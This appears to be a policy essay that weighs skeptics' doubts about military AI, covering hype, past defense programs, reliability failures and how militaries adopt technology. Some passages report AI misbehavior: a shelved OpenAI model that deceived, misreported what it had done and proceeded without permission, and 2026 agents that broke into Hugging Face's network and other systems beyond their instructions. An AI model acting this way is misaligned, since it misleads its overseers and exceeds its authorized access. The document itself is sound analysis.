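Companies can also gain good publicity from some sacrifices. In the same statement, Amodei says Anthropic gave up "several hundred million dollars" in revenue by cutting off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party. The figure is the company's own, and he offers it as proof that Anthropic has defended America's lead.

### What officials can check

When the Pentagon announced its 2025 awards, Heidy Khlaaf, the AI Now Institute's chief AI scientist, objected that nobody had properly assessed the models. In the institute's *Experts worry about transparency, unforeseen risks as DOD forges ahead*, she says independent assessment of suppliers' claims has always been a core requirement for military and safety-critical systems. She took the Pentagon's enthusiasm for commercially available models as a sign that it had skipped this step.

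By 2026, officials had more evidence for judging the companies' claims. Independent evaluators had confirmed some of the claims about hacking. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the UK government's AI Security Institute found GPT-6 Astra more likely than two earlier OpenAI models to carry out unauthorized attacks in simulation. The Pentagon could also judge from experience, because its staff had used Claude for intelligence analysis and operational planning. It kept pursuing work with Anthropic even after publicly designating the company a security risk, Judge Lin noted in the ruling described in Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* reports that seventeen former national security officials told the appeals court the Pentagon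 was still interested in Claude Mythos, a model with advanced cyber skills. Since the Pentagon still wanted Anthropic's products despite the designation, it probably wasn't relying on the company's sales talk.

All of this concerns what models can do today. Nobody can test whether AGI will arrive by 2028 or whether it would decide a war, and Lindsay and AI Now complain most about those claims. The suspicion that companies inflate their claims is therefore strongest for forecasts and weakest for hacking skills.

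### Can alarm be marketing too?

In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October, and this case is harder for skeptics to explain. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that the company confirmed the decision on the eve of its developer conference, when it would normally want something to show. Skeptics usually reply that a company advertises a model's power by calling it too dangerous to release.

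The reply doesn't fit this case very well, because the faults were unflattering. According to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, sometimes misreported what it had or hadn't done, and pressed on with tasks without asking permission. Few banks or armies want to buy a model with those faults. But OpenAI also had ordinary business reasons to hold it back, since an agent that exceeds its instructions can bring lawsuits and lose customers. The decision shows that safety tests can stop a launch at OpenAI, but it is weak evidence about whether the company believes its own forecasts of AGI.

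An AI company's warnings about its models can also be used against it, even if they were meant as marketing. *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight* (Foretek, 2026) reports that in November a think tank aligned with Trump urged the appeals court not to rehear Anthropic's case, citing the company's own statements about the dangers of frontier models.

The suspicion risks becoming impossible to refute if promises, warnings and turning down a customer all count as ways to sell AI. Lindsay makes the same complaint about AGI forecasters, who predict both order and chaos. A fairer test is whether the company lost more by an action than it could reasonably have expected to gain. Anthropic's refusal probably passes that test. OpenAI's decision is harder to judge, and full-page advertisements clearly fail.

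A motive to exaggerate doesn't make a claim false. Drug companies have reason to exaggerate what their drugs do, but many of the drugs work. Regulators therefore give the company's word little weight and ask for trials.

Suppose an official thinks there is a 20 percent chance of AGI within five years, and a company announces that AGI is near. If companies are equally likely to say this whether or not it is true, the announcement is no evidence and the official should stay at 20 percent. If they would say it 90 percent of the time when it was true and 60 percent of the time when it was false, the official should move up to about 27 percent. In neither case should the official go below 20 percent. Exposing the sales pitch removes one reason for thinking AGI is close, but it is not a reason to think AGI is far away, though some skeptics write as if it were. Officials should discount Nvidia's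 claims that chip sales to China are harmless in the same way.

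## What do earlier defense technology booms show?

Many skeptics think history is a better reason to expect disappointment than the companies' motives. In *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus*, an article about why military automation keeps falling short of its promise, Lindsay (2023) writes that war at machine speed "is just 10 years away, and it always will be". Four episodes since 1983 seem to support him. In three, the Pentagon paid for a technology that never did what its sponsors had promised, and in the other it prepared for an attack that hasn't happened.

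### Strategic Computing, 1983 to 1993

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds risky research for the Pentagon, spent an extra $1 billion over ten years trying to build machines that could see, hear, speak and think like people. The historians Roland and Shiman give the fullest account in *Strategic Computing* (2002). DARPA commissioned the book but later withdrew its funding for it. One official had worried that a favorable history would look like a whitewash and that the agency's enemies would use an unfavorable one.

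Robert Kahn, who ran DARPA's computing office, wanted to fund better chips, computer designs and AI software and then see what they made possible. Robert Cooper, the agency's director, thought Congress and the armed services would only pay for products. Kahn considered it somewhat futile to name products in advance, according to Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot's Associate, and Battle Management*, but Cooper sold the program by offering the Army a self-driving vehicle, the Air Force an electronic assistant for pilots, and the Navy software to help run a battle.

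The vehicle became the showcase, and its builder, Martin Marietta, had to pass public demonstrations on a fixed schedule, to which DARPA invited the press. The eight-ton machine passed a demonstration in November 1985, but shadows, asphalt patches, dirt on the road and the low autumn sun all confused it. The engineers met their deadlines by building little more than the next demonstration required. One program for avoiding obstacles worked on roads but not in a parking lot. Before one demonstration, the engineers ran more than 400 tests in two months, which left university researchers little chance to try riskier ideas on the vehicle.

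DARPA eventually cancelled both the vehicle and the pilot's assistant. It shifted its attention to faster computers for numerical work, and Congress never demanded an accounting. Roland and Shiman blame a failure to connect the parts. The applications depended on computer vision and expert systems (programs that apply rules collected from human specialists), and neither worked well enough. Roland and Shiman argue that nobody could have planned how to connect components that researchers had not yet invented.

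Some of the money was well spent. Speech recognition met or beat its 1983 goals, and the Navy got two planning systems that it found useful. A logistics system called DART helped the United States in the 1991 Gulf War, and Roland and Shiman repeat a claim that DART alone justified everything the program had spent on AI.

### The Strategic Defense Initiative

President Reagan announced a much bigger project in March 1983. The Strategic Defense Initiative, which critics called Star Wars, was supposed to destroy Soviet nuclear missiles in flight, partly with weapons in space. Computers would have to run much of the battle because a defender would have only minutes to act. The program had received $20.9 billion by fiscal 1991, according to *Strategic Defense Initiative Program* (1991), a report by Congress's audit agency, the General Accounting Office (GAO). GAO's *Ballistic Missile Defense*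 (1994) refers to an investment of $30 billion.

David Parnas, a computer scientist, resigned from the program's advisory panel on battle software because he thought nobody could make the software trustworthy. In Lindsay's retelling of his argument, the programmers would have to guess what Soviet missiles and decoys looked like, and the Soviets could change them on the day of the attack. Nobody could test the system under realistic conditions before it was needed. Military software normally becomes reliable because people fix it in the field, and Parnas recalled programmers flying out to Navy ships by helicopter to do so. A nuclear war lasting 30 to 90 minutes would leave no time for that. He also complained that colleagues privately agreed with him but wanted the project to continue because it might fund good research.

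Official claims about the Strategic Defense Initiative's interceptors went further than the evidence supported. GAO's *Strategic Defense Initiative* (March 1992) found that estimates of how well one space-based interceptor would work came from simulations with many unproven assumptions. A second audit, also titled *Strategic Defense Initiative* (1992), examined seven flight tests of early interceptors. The program office had claimed five successes, but it had described some results inaccurately in four of the seven tests. It called one test 90 percent successful after cutting back the objectives, and it never ran the harder daytime tests.

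The United States never built the shield. President George H. W. Bush redirected the program toward defense against limited missile strikes in January 1991, and the Soviet Union collapsed later that year. Parnas's prediction was therefore never tested, although nobody has since built what he called impossible.

### Future Combat Systems

In the late 1990s some American officers began to argue that networks would transform war. If every vehicle, aircraft and soldier shared the same picture of the battlefield, a force could find its enemy early and strike first. They called this network-centric warfare, and it shaped the Army's Future Combat Systems, the largest acquisition program the service had ever planned. The Army wanted brigades of new vehicles, drones, robots and sensors, linked by a wireless network. The manned vehicles were to weigh less than 20 tons so that a C-130 transport plane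 could carry them. Instead of heavy armor, good information about the enemy was supposed to protect them.

Defense Secretary Robert Gates cancelled Future Combat Systems in 2009, by which time the Army had spent, by most estimates, $18 billion to $20 billion. According to *Lessons from the Army's Future Combat Systems Program* (2012), a study the Army requested from RAND, the two most important capabilities, transport by C-130 and real-time intelligence about the enemy, had the weakest technical basis. Army leaders treated wargames as proof that the concept worked and paid too little attention to the assumptions built into them. The program passed its main development decision before anyone had done the technical analysis for most of the requirements, and its publicity ran well ahead of its progress. The planners had designed the brigades mainly for major conventional combat. They underestimated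 how different the intelligence needs of other wars would be until the Army was already fighting insurgents in Iraq and Afghanistan.

RAND nevertheless judged that the Army's intent had been largely correct, and criticized how the Army carried out the program. This distinction matters for anyone citing the program as evidence against AI, because an army can choose the right technology and still fail to build anything with it.

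### The cyber Pearl Harbor

The last case is the threat of cyber war. In October 2012 Defense Secretary Leon Panetta warned of a "cyber Pearl Harbor", in which hackers might derail trains, contaminate water supplies and shut down the power grid across large parts of the country. Lindsay writes that myths of cyber war spurred major investment in cybersecurity. No single budget covers the spending, because it was spread over many agencies and much of it went on ordinary network protection they needed anyway.

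No cyberattack on the scale Panetta warned of has happened. Hackers cut power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine in December 2015, but only for a few hours. The NotPetya malware of 2017 did roughly $10 billion of damage worldwide, mostly to companies. When Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, it relied on missiles and artillery, and Lindsay describes cyber operations as common but marginal in the war.

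This is the weakest of the four cases for the skeptics. Panetta gave no date, and a warning can look wrong in hindsight because it led people to strengthen their defenses. The hackers able to do such damage may also have worked for governments that feared retaliation. The lack of a catastrophe is some evidence that the danger was exaggerated, but better defenses or fear of retaliation could also explain it.

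### How much of the pattern repeats?

Skeptics infer from cases like these that sponsors get money by being optimistic, then demonstrate the technology under favorable conditions. In their account, the cost of making the parts work together becomes clear late, and the enemy adapts. Some of the four cases fit this account better than others.

| Case | Favorable demonstrations | Rewards for bold claims | Integration trouble found late | Enemy adapts |
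|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic Computing | Yes, on a familiar test road | Yes | Yes | Never tested |
| Strategic Defense Initiative | Yes, in interceptor flights | Yes | Predicted, never tested | Predicted, never tested |
| Future Combat Systems | Yes, in wargames | Yes | Yes | Partly, since it faced a different kind of war |
| Cyber Pearl Harbor | No | Yes, for alarm | Doesn't apply | Unclear |

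Only the rewards for bold claims appear in every row, but successful programs have them too. The United States built the atomic bomb partly out of an exaggerated fear of a German one, and the weapon still worked. Late trouble with integration is more informative, because it did great damage in the two programs that got far enough to attempt integration.

The enemy's adaptation is mostly a forecast, and Lindsay's 2023 article develops this part of the argument furthest. He treats current AI as a machine for prediction, which he defines broadly as filling in missing information, such as a translation, the label on an image or the next line of code. As prediction gets cheaper, data becomes more valuable, and so does judgment about what to predict and what to do with the answer. Businesses can supply both because they work within stable institutions. A ride-hailing company has standard maps,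 data from millions of past trips and a clear goal, which is to get a passenger across town and charge for the ride. Wars, by contrast, are rare and unlike one another, the people fighting them disagree about their aims, and the enemy has a strong incentive to corrupt the data or move the fight somewhere the system has no data on.

He concludes that military AI will do best where military work is most like office work, in logistics, personnel, medicine and some intelligence work. The results of Strategic Computing fit this surprisingly well. DART handled logistics and the Navy's systems handled planning, but the vehicle that had to cope with open ground never succeeded.

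Some of his argument has aged, though. Lindsay checks war against eight conditions that the economist Erik Brynjolfsson and the computer scientist Tom Mitchell had set out for tasks that suit machine learning. One is that the task shouldn't need long chains of reasoning that draw on background knowledge or common sense. That limit was sensible when they wrote, but it matters much less now that models can write large programs or, as GPT-6 Astra did, work out the rules of an unfamiliar game. Whether war meets the other conditions, such as clear goals and a situation that doesn't change quickly, depends more on war than on AI, and better models won't make politicians agree on a war's goals.

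### Would a different list give different odds?

A reference class is the set of past cases that someone uses to estimate the chances of a new one. These four cases come to mind because they disappointed people, so they aren't a random sample. A believer in AGI could just as easily name nuclear weapons, radar and precision-guided weapons, all of which changed war.

Two of those, radar and guided bombs, had embarrassing early years. On the morning of the Pearl Harbor attack, Army radar operators in Hawaii detected the incoming Japanese aircraft, but the officer who took their call told them not to worry about it. In 1967 the US Navy hit the Thanh Hoa bridge in North Vietnam with television-guided bombs, but it stayed up until American aircraft brought it down with laser-guided bombs in 1972. Someone writing a history of defense technology booms in 1968 might well have listed guided bombs among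 the failures.

Laplace's rule of succession is a simple way to estimate a probability from a short list of cases. It adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the count, so a few failures in a row don't reduce the estimate to zero. With no successes in four cases, the estimated chance of success for the next technology is 1 in 6.

| List of cases | Changed war | Estimate for the next one |
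|---|---|---|
| The four cases above | 0 of 4 | 17% |
| Plus nuclear weapons, radar and precision-guided weapons | 3 of 7 | 44% |
| Plus the nuclear-powered bomber, which never flew on nuclear power | 3 of 8 | 40% |
| The same eight, with missile defense counted as a success | 4 of 8 | 50% |

One of the small interceptors in the flight tests that GAO criticized in 1992, the Lightweight Exoatmospheric Projectile, led to the warhead of the Navy's SM-3 missile, which American destroyers used against Iranian ballistic missiles in April 2024. That was a much smaller task than stopping a Soviet attack. Favorable testing also continued after the original program ended, and GAO's *Missile Defense* (2002) records that testers reduced the number of decoys in later flights. Whether missile defense failed depends on whether one is judging Reagan's promise or the technology, and in what year.

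A few reasonable choices can move the estimate from 17 to 50 percent, so it is not much use as a forecast of AI's military importance. The same history better supports the narrower claim that programs that promise to combine many immature technologies into one system by a fixed date tend to miss the date. There are exceptions, notably the Manhattan Project.

### Private money

AI also differs from all four cases in who pays for it. Strategic Computing depended on DARPA's money. Thinking Machines, a computer company that DARPA supported heavily, stopped making hardware, and some people blamed the agency for shielding it from the market for too long. Strategic Computing cost about a fortieth of what OpenAI raised from investors in March 2025, and inflation doesn't narrow the gap by much. AI companies also sell to hundreds of millions of people outside the military, so their models can improve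 even if every military AI program fails.

Carnegie Mellon University kept working on its own self-driving research vehicles after DARPA's Army version ended, and companies now carry paying passengers in driverless cars on city streets. This took decades longer than Cooper had promised, and most of the money came from outside DARPA. The history of military programs is therefore a poor guide to how fast AI itself will advance.

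Private investors can withdraw funding too. Lindsay thinks AI is probably in the manic phase of a bubble and worries more about a financial crisis when it bursts than about superintelligence. A crash would slow the training of new models, which depends on enormous spending. But the dot-com crash of 2000 ruined many companies without stopping the spread of the internet, and whether investors keep funding AI is a separate question from whether the Pentagon can manage a program.

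The old cases still apply to military integration. Private investors have little reason to pay for connecting a model to decades-old radios and classified networks, or for the training and doctrine that soldiers would need to use it while an enemy jams their signals. The Pentagon has to do that work itself, and Future Combat Systems never finished the same kind of work.

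## Is current AI reliable enough for war?

Dario Amodei of Anthropic told the Pentagon that today's models were not reliable enough to run fully autonomous weapons, and many skeptics would say the same about less dangerous jobs. They worry most about brittleness, the tendency of a system that performs well in tests to fail when conditions change. Test scores predict performance in the field only if conditions there resemble those tested, and an enemy will try to create different ones.

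### Project Maven and other failures outside the test

The Pentagon learned early that AI trained on footage from one place may need adjusting in another. It started Project Maven in 2017 to find people, vehicles and buildings in drone video that analysts had no time to watch. That December, Jack Shanahan, the Air Force general in charge, told Defense One that a model sent to a new location might encounter more scrub, fewer buildings, or animals that weren't in its training footage. He said the software still worked, but his team had to refine it during the first days of a deployment. The problem persisted. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that soldiers of the 18th Airborne Corps could correctly identify a tank 84 percent of the time, compared with about 60 percent for Maven, whose accuracy fell below 30 percent in snow. The corps still found Maven useful because it was much faster than people.

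Shanahan, now retired, wrote the foreword to the survey report *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) with Philip Reiner, who heads the institute that ran the survey. They call this the hardest-won lesson of the Pentagon's early experience. They write that algorithms "fail exactly where the data is dirtiest", where testing falls short and when the stakes are highest. These conditions tend to occur together. An army can film its training ranges for years, but it has little footage of a future war to train on.

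When data is scarce, testers can also miss a weakness. In 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson described an experimental Air Force target-recognition program. Its developers had trained it on images of a single missile, taken at a slant by one sensor. When they gave it images of several missiles from almost directly overhead, it was right about 25 percent of the time, although its confidence scores implied 90 percent accuracy. Simpson blamed the training data, not the algorithm.

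Old data can be as harmful as missing data. In February 2026 an American strike hit a school in Minab, Iran, and killed nearly 200 children and adults. Commanders had ignored a warning about badly outdated intelligence, according to CNN reporting summarized in Russian by Report's *Демократы в Сенате США потребовали расследовать ошибочный отчет ИИ о китайском судне* (2026). Three Democratic senators later cited public reports that an AI targeting platform had relied on the old data. Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* notes that nothing they released independently confirms this. If the reports are right, better software would not have helped much unless someone had also updated the data.

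An enemy can also deceive a system on purpose, as Lindsay warned. The best-known example comes from Paul Scharre's 2023 book *Four Battlegrounds*. Engineers working for DARPA spent several days teaching a system to detect approaching people, using Marines walking around as examples. They then challenged eight Marines to reach the system without setting it off, and all eight succeeded. Two somersaulted, two hid under a cardboard box, and one dressed as a fir tree. It was only an exercise, but the Marines needed no knowledge of the software to beat it. Engineers could retrain the system to recognize a walking box, but the Marines would then try a different trick.

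### The false report about a Chinese ship

Language models can write fluent but false accounts of the evidence, which Maven's early software couldn't do. Lillis and Cohen (2026) described a serious case in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, published by CNN on 18 September. Ten days later, Biddle (2026) argued in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, a commentary for The Intercept, that the incident could have led to human extinction.

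During the war with Iran that spring, an analyst at Special Operations Command gave a chatbot a mix of classified signals intelligence and open sources and asked it about the cargo manifest of a Chinese ship in the Middle East. The chatbot wrongly identified the cargo as components of a nuclear weapons program, according to The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot’s false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war*. The analyst then used AI again to turn this finding into a standard intelligence report, which circulated across the military. American forces prepared to intercept the ship. Shortly before the operation was due to begin, officials looked more closely at the intelligence, found the mistake and called off the operation.

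All of this comes from CNN's anonymous sources. Israel National News' *AI-generated false report nearly triggered US military action against Chinese ship* says that four of them described the military moving to intercept the ship, two said armed personnel were preparing to board, and two said aircraft were already in the air. Only one called the intelligence report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war". The Pentagon has neither confirmed nor denied the story. An official told The Daily Beast, in a statement for *Pentagon Pete's AI Strategy Almost Started War With China*, that the department was committed to verifying intelligence rigorously, but declined to discuss specific intelligence reports. The senators who wrote about Minab asked inspectors general to investigate this case too, but they were also relying on press reports.

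Perfil's *Estados Unidos estuvo a punto de abordar un barco chino* points out that the ship's name, the date and the model are also not public, and CNN couldn't find out what the ship was carrying. It is unclear whether the chatbot invented the nuclear components or misread a real entry in the manifest. The chatbot gave no orders, but an analyst trusted its answer, other people passed the report on, and commanders planned an operation around it. AI seems to have introduced the error and then made it look like ordinary intelligence, and the second may have done more damage.

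Biddle's headline goes beyond the evidence. People have made almost the same mistake without AI. In 1993 American officials said that a Chinese container ship, the *Yinhe*, was taking ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. The US Navy shadowed it for weeks, and inspectors searched it in a Saudi port and found none. China was furious, but there was no war. Boarding a ship by force during another war would have been more dangerous, though nobody can say how China would have responded.

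The people CNN interviewed were at least as worried about the analysts as about the software. Several said younger analysts were more likely to trust AI tools without enough scrutiny, according to Outlook India's *How A False AI Nuclear Report ‘Almost Started A War’*, and some officials said the tools had put analysts under pressure to produce intelligence faster. Soldiers' excessive trust in machines predates chatbots. In 2003, Patriot missile batteries in Iraq shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three aviators. The Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory panel, later found that the batteries ran largely automatically and that the Army had trained their crews to trust the software.

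Distrusting a correct computer can also kill people. In 1988 the computers of the cruiser USS *Vincennes* correctly showed an Iranian airliner climbing, but the crew believed it was diving toward them and shot it down, killing 290 people. Telling operators to be more skeptical of machines therefore does little good unless they can also find out when the machine is right.

### Why long tasks are harder

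AI companies increasingly sell agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks with many steps, such as planning a resupply or searching a network for flaws. Small error rates matter much more in these tasks than in a short job like checking a manifest. If every step has to go right and the steps fail independently, an agent that is 99 percent reliable at each step has about an 82 percent chance of finishing a 20-step task (0.99^20).

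| Reliability of each step | Success over 20 steps | Success over 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 36% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 82% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 98% | 90% |

The calculation is too pessimistic for work in which someone can notice and fix mistakes. If a checker catches and fixes four out of five errors, steps that were 95 percent reliable become effectively 99 percent reliable, and the chance of success over 20 steps rises from 36 to 82 percent. But the checker has to be independent. The analyst in the ship case used AI twice, and the second use only presented the first one's mistake in a new form.

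METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures how well they handle long tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's time horizon as the length of task it is predicted to complete at a stated success rate, measured by the time a human expert needs rather than the time the model takes. According to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, METR runs each model about eight times on each task, then fits a curve that predicts the chance of success from the logarithm of the human time. The 50 percent horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts success half the time. The 80 percent horizon is always shorter, because models do better on shorter tasks.

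In May 2026, METR estimated that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had a 50 percent horizon of at least 16 hours, meaning it could complete about half of tasks that take people that long. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable because it has too few tasks of that length. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that the model's 80 percent horizon, the task length at which it succeeds four times out of five, was only about 3 hours.

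Most military uses would need better odds than that. Fitting a curve of the kind METR uses to the two published values gives a horizon of about four minutes at 99 percent success, or less if the true 50 percent figure is above 16 hours. This extrapolation is rough, and a few faulty test questions could shift it a lot, but it shows how misleading the 16-hour figure would be for anyone choosing a system to run unsupervised. METR's tasks also all involve software, and nobody in them is trying to deceive the model.

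The gap matters more when a mistake would do more harm or be harder to catch. A success rate of four in five is excellent for drafting a program that a computer can test in minutes, but it would be terrible for deciding which ships to board.

### What testing could settle

Elbaum and Panter, in *DoD's AI Balancing Act*, argue that claims both for and against military AI go further than testing supports. Some companies, they write, have marketed language models as ready to replace human analysts at piecing together sensitive intelligence. Such claims tend to ignore fabricated answers and the need for large, clean and secure datasets, which the Pentagon often lacks. On the other side, several studies gave unmodified commercial models a simulated crisis and found that they escalated unpredictably, often to nuclear war. In their own study, Elbaum and Panter found that adding an instruction such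 as "be cautious" or "consider de-escalation" made escalation significantly less common, and they expect custom-built systems with safety controls to do even better.

This is a fair criticism of the earlier studies, but it isn't entirely reassuring. If two words in a prompt can change a model's advice about nuclear war, a hurried officer could change it by accident. The military's systems may also be less carefully built than Elbaum and Panter assume. A former senior official told CNN that the government's internal tools "are mostly just copies of the commercial stuff wearing lipstick". If so, tests of commercial models are more relevant than Elbaum and Panter suggest.

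They ask the Pentagon to hire its own technical evaluators so that it doesn't have to rely on vendors' demonstrations, to introduce each system in stages and keep measuring how it performs, and to train senior officials and program managers to judge what they are buying. Introducing systems in stages is a good way to handle the trouble Maven had with unfamiliar terrain, because the errors show up while few people depend on the software. It works less well against deception, since a competent enemy would save its best tricks until a war began.

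The Pentagon is some way from meeting these requests. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes an October audit in which the GAO surveyed officials on 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Three of the ten didn't know whether anyone would keep monitoring their system after deployment. Four said their project's requirements didn't align with the department's principles for responsible AI. By February, the division that helps teach those principles had hired only three of the ten people it was allowed to hire. Ten projects is a small sample, and some were at an early stage. Six officials also said their teams had identified risks in using the systems in operations, which is partly a good sign, because teams that test their systems find more risks to report.

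In *Artificial Intelligence And War*, Kuntz (2025) finds no sign of measures that would let a commander predict how AI systems will perform across a whole battle, although some individual programs measure their accuracy very well. She thinks the United States urgently needs networks that can detect an invasion force, assign a weapon to each target and fire, possibly without waiting for a person. But she also thinks the country can't responsibly build them until it can predict their mistakes.

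### When agents exceed their instructions

A different kind of failure became prominent in 2026, when AI agents repeatedly acted outside the limits their developers had set. In July, two OpenAI models broke into the network of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets (Sherman, 2026, *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence*). Anthropic has disclosed break-ins by its own models during testing. Biddle compares these cases to a guided missile that veers off course during a test.

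The comparison holds for control but not for skill. A stray missile usually lands somewhere useless, whereas these agents got into networks that other companies were trying to protect. A reliable agent does its assigned task and nothing else, and these agents failed the second requirement partly because they were so capable. A weaker model given the same opportunity would probably have failed to break in. The incidents therefore support the skeptics who say that commanders should not trust agents with weapons or open access to networks. They don't support the claim that AI is less capable than its makers say, and if anything they are evidence against it.

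### Unfit for use today, or far from AGI?

A system's unfitness for war doesn't imply that AGI is far off, though skeptics sometimes infer one from the other. A system can be reliable without being general. According to Kuntz, Israel's Iron Dome reportedly stops 90 percent of the missiles fired at the areas it covers, but it can't do anything else. A system could also match people across most cognitive tasks and still be unfit for many military jobs, because an enemy could deceive it or because nobody had tested it in the right conditions.

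Unreliability would be better evidence about when AGI will arrive if reliability weren't improving. Kannegieter's case in 2024 rested partly on the expectation that fabricated answers would take years to fix. He would have had support if the length of tasks AI can complete 80 percent of the time had stayed flat while the length it can complete 50 percent of the time grew. Both have grown quickly since 2023, though the gap between them remains wide.

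AI companies also don't need the reliability that armies do. A model that fails one time in five is still very useful for AI research, because the company can run the model's code and keep what works. Aschenbrenner's forecast depends on AI speeding up research in this way, which could happen well before any system is safe to put in charge of a missile battery.

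## How fast do militaries take up new technology?

After buying even a perfectly reliable model, an army would still have to connect it to its data and networks, and officers would have to change how they plan and fight. Skeptics expect diffusion, the spread of a technology from invention to routine use, to take years or decades in the military. They rely mainly on two theories, one from former Pentagon official Michael Horowitz and one from political scientist Jeffrey Ding.

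### Money and organizational change

Horowitz's theory of adoption capacity is that financial and organizational demands determine how fast a military innovation spreads and who gains from it. The financial demands depend on how much each unit costs and whether commercial buyers also want the underlying technology. The organizational demands depend on how far a force has to change what it sees as its main job, and whose status would suffer. Expensive innovations that need little reorganization favor rich states, while cheap ones that need a lot of reorganization favor newer or more flexible forces.

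Horowitz gives the aircraft carrier as an example in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018). Britain invented it, but the Royal Navy was so committed to battleships that it valued carrier aircraft mostly as spotters for them. The United States and Japan had less invested in battleships and saw that carriers could strike on their own. Even after the best use of carriers was known, the Soviet Union tried for decades to master carrier warfare and failed.

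Some uses of AI require militaries to change much more than others. Horowitz thought Project Maven was comparatively easy to adopt because software that analyzes drone video faster doesn't threaten any prestigious career. Replacing crewed aircraft with swarms of cheap drones would threaten the fighter pilots who dominate the Air Force. He blames bureaucratic resistance for the military never funding production of the X-47B, an experimental drone that could take off from and land on an aircraft carrier by itself.

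The theory therefore predicts that militaries will adopt AI quickly where it does an existing job better and slowly where it changes the job. But the theory becomes circular if analysts judge a military's capacity for change only by whether it changed, because it then fits any outcome and so can't predict one. Horowitz acknowledges this problem in arguments about military culture, and arguments about organizational capacity need the same care.

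### Electricity and the skills to use it

Ding's theory concerns general-purpose technologies, such as the steam engine, electricity and the computer. These technologies keep improving and have many uses, and most of their benefit comes from changes in the technologies around them. *Engines of Power* (Ding and Dafoe, 2021) applied this idea to war, using electricity as the main case.

| Date | Step in the spread of electricity |
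|---|---|
| 1871 | The electric dynamo |
| 1884 | The steam turbine generator |
| 1898 | All the forts in New York harbor have dynamos for searchlights |
| 1914 | About half of Britain's battle fleet can fire its guns from one central director |
| 1920s | Electricity has its full effect on manufacturing productivity |
| Second World War | Electricity has spread across a wide range of military uses |

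Electric motors took a long time to bring large gains to factories. Replacing a steam engine with one saved little energy while the motor still drove every machine through the same shafts and belts. The large gains came after owners gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the floor. These changes also required better machine tools and central power stations.

In Ding's account, broad skills matter more than being first to invent. Russia pioneered electronic countermeasures in combat in 1904, but it had few electrical engineers and little electrical industry to build on, and it fell behind. Its electricity production per person did not reach Britain's 1910 level until 1930. Ding makes a similar point about Japan in a later book, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *From laboratory to hegemony*. Japan led in semiconductors and consumer electronics in the 1980s, but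 the United States had far more programmers and computer scientists, so it used computers more widely and gained more from them.

The two theories differ on who benefits. Horowitz argued in 2018 that commercial technologies spread quickly, so AI could narrow the gap between leading militaries and the rest, though he listed reasons why it might not. Ding and Dafoe think laggards often fail to catch up, because buying one dynamo is much easier than electrifying an army. Skeptics also disagree about which country is ahead in putting AI to use. Ding concludes in his book that the United States is better placed than China to build the necessary skills. Sebastian Mallaby, who toured Chinese technology companies in March 2026, said on the Council on Foreign Relations podcast that they focus closely on applications, such as cameras that inspect bullet trains from below.

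Electricity is an imperfect guide to how long AI will take to change militaries. The factory boom came fifty years after the dynamo of 1871, but nobody knows which year in AI's history corresponds to 1871. Electrification also required new power stations and wiring, while a new AI model can reach millions of computers that already exist. Ding and Dafoe expect AI to transform military power, plausibly as much as electricity did, but later and less predictably than people who focus on autonomous weapons assume.

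### What a tenfold speedup saves

Skeptics are unimpressed by AI that does one task much faster because the other tasks still take as long as before. Suppose a weapons program takes ten years, two of them for design. If AI makes design ten times faster, it takes 0.2 years, but testing, production and training still take eight, so the program takes 8.2 years. Even instant design would only bring it down to eight. Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law. If a share *p* of the work becomes *s* times faster, the new time is (1 − *p*) + *p*/*s* of the old one.

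The result can be very different for software. A weekly update might take four working days to write and one to test, with permission to release it already in place. Coding ten times faster would cut the total from five days to 1.4. If the same update also had to wait 125 working days for a security approval, the total would fall only from 130 days to 126.4.

| Project | Time now | Part that AI makes ten times faster | New time | Saving |
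|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons program | 10 years | 2 years of design | 8.2 years | 18% |
| Weekly software update | 5 working days | 4 days of coding | 1.4 days | 72% |
| Same update, awaiting approval | 130 working days | 4 days of coding | 126.4 days | 3% |

The skeptics' conclusion depends on the other stages staying as slow as they are now. If AI also halved the remaining eight years of the weapons program, for instance by finding design faults in simulation before anyone built a prototype, the total would fall to 4.2 years. AI can't make steel harden or recruits learn ten times faster, but much of that time is spent on analysis, paperwork and waiting for decisions.

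### How many companies use AI?

In Ding's theory, civilian adoption matters to the military because the military draws on civilian engineers and suppliers. The Census Bureau surveys American businesses about their AI use every two weeks. In early November 2025, 17.3 percent said they had used AI in the previous two weeks, according to *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a chart of the official data by the consultancy Kent Applied. Tran's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026) puts the share at 22 percent by the end of July 2026, four points higher than at the start of the year. It reached 24.6 percent in early October. At that pace, half of American firms would be using AI in about three more years.

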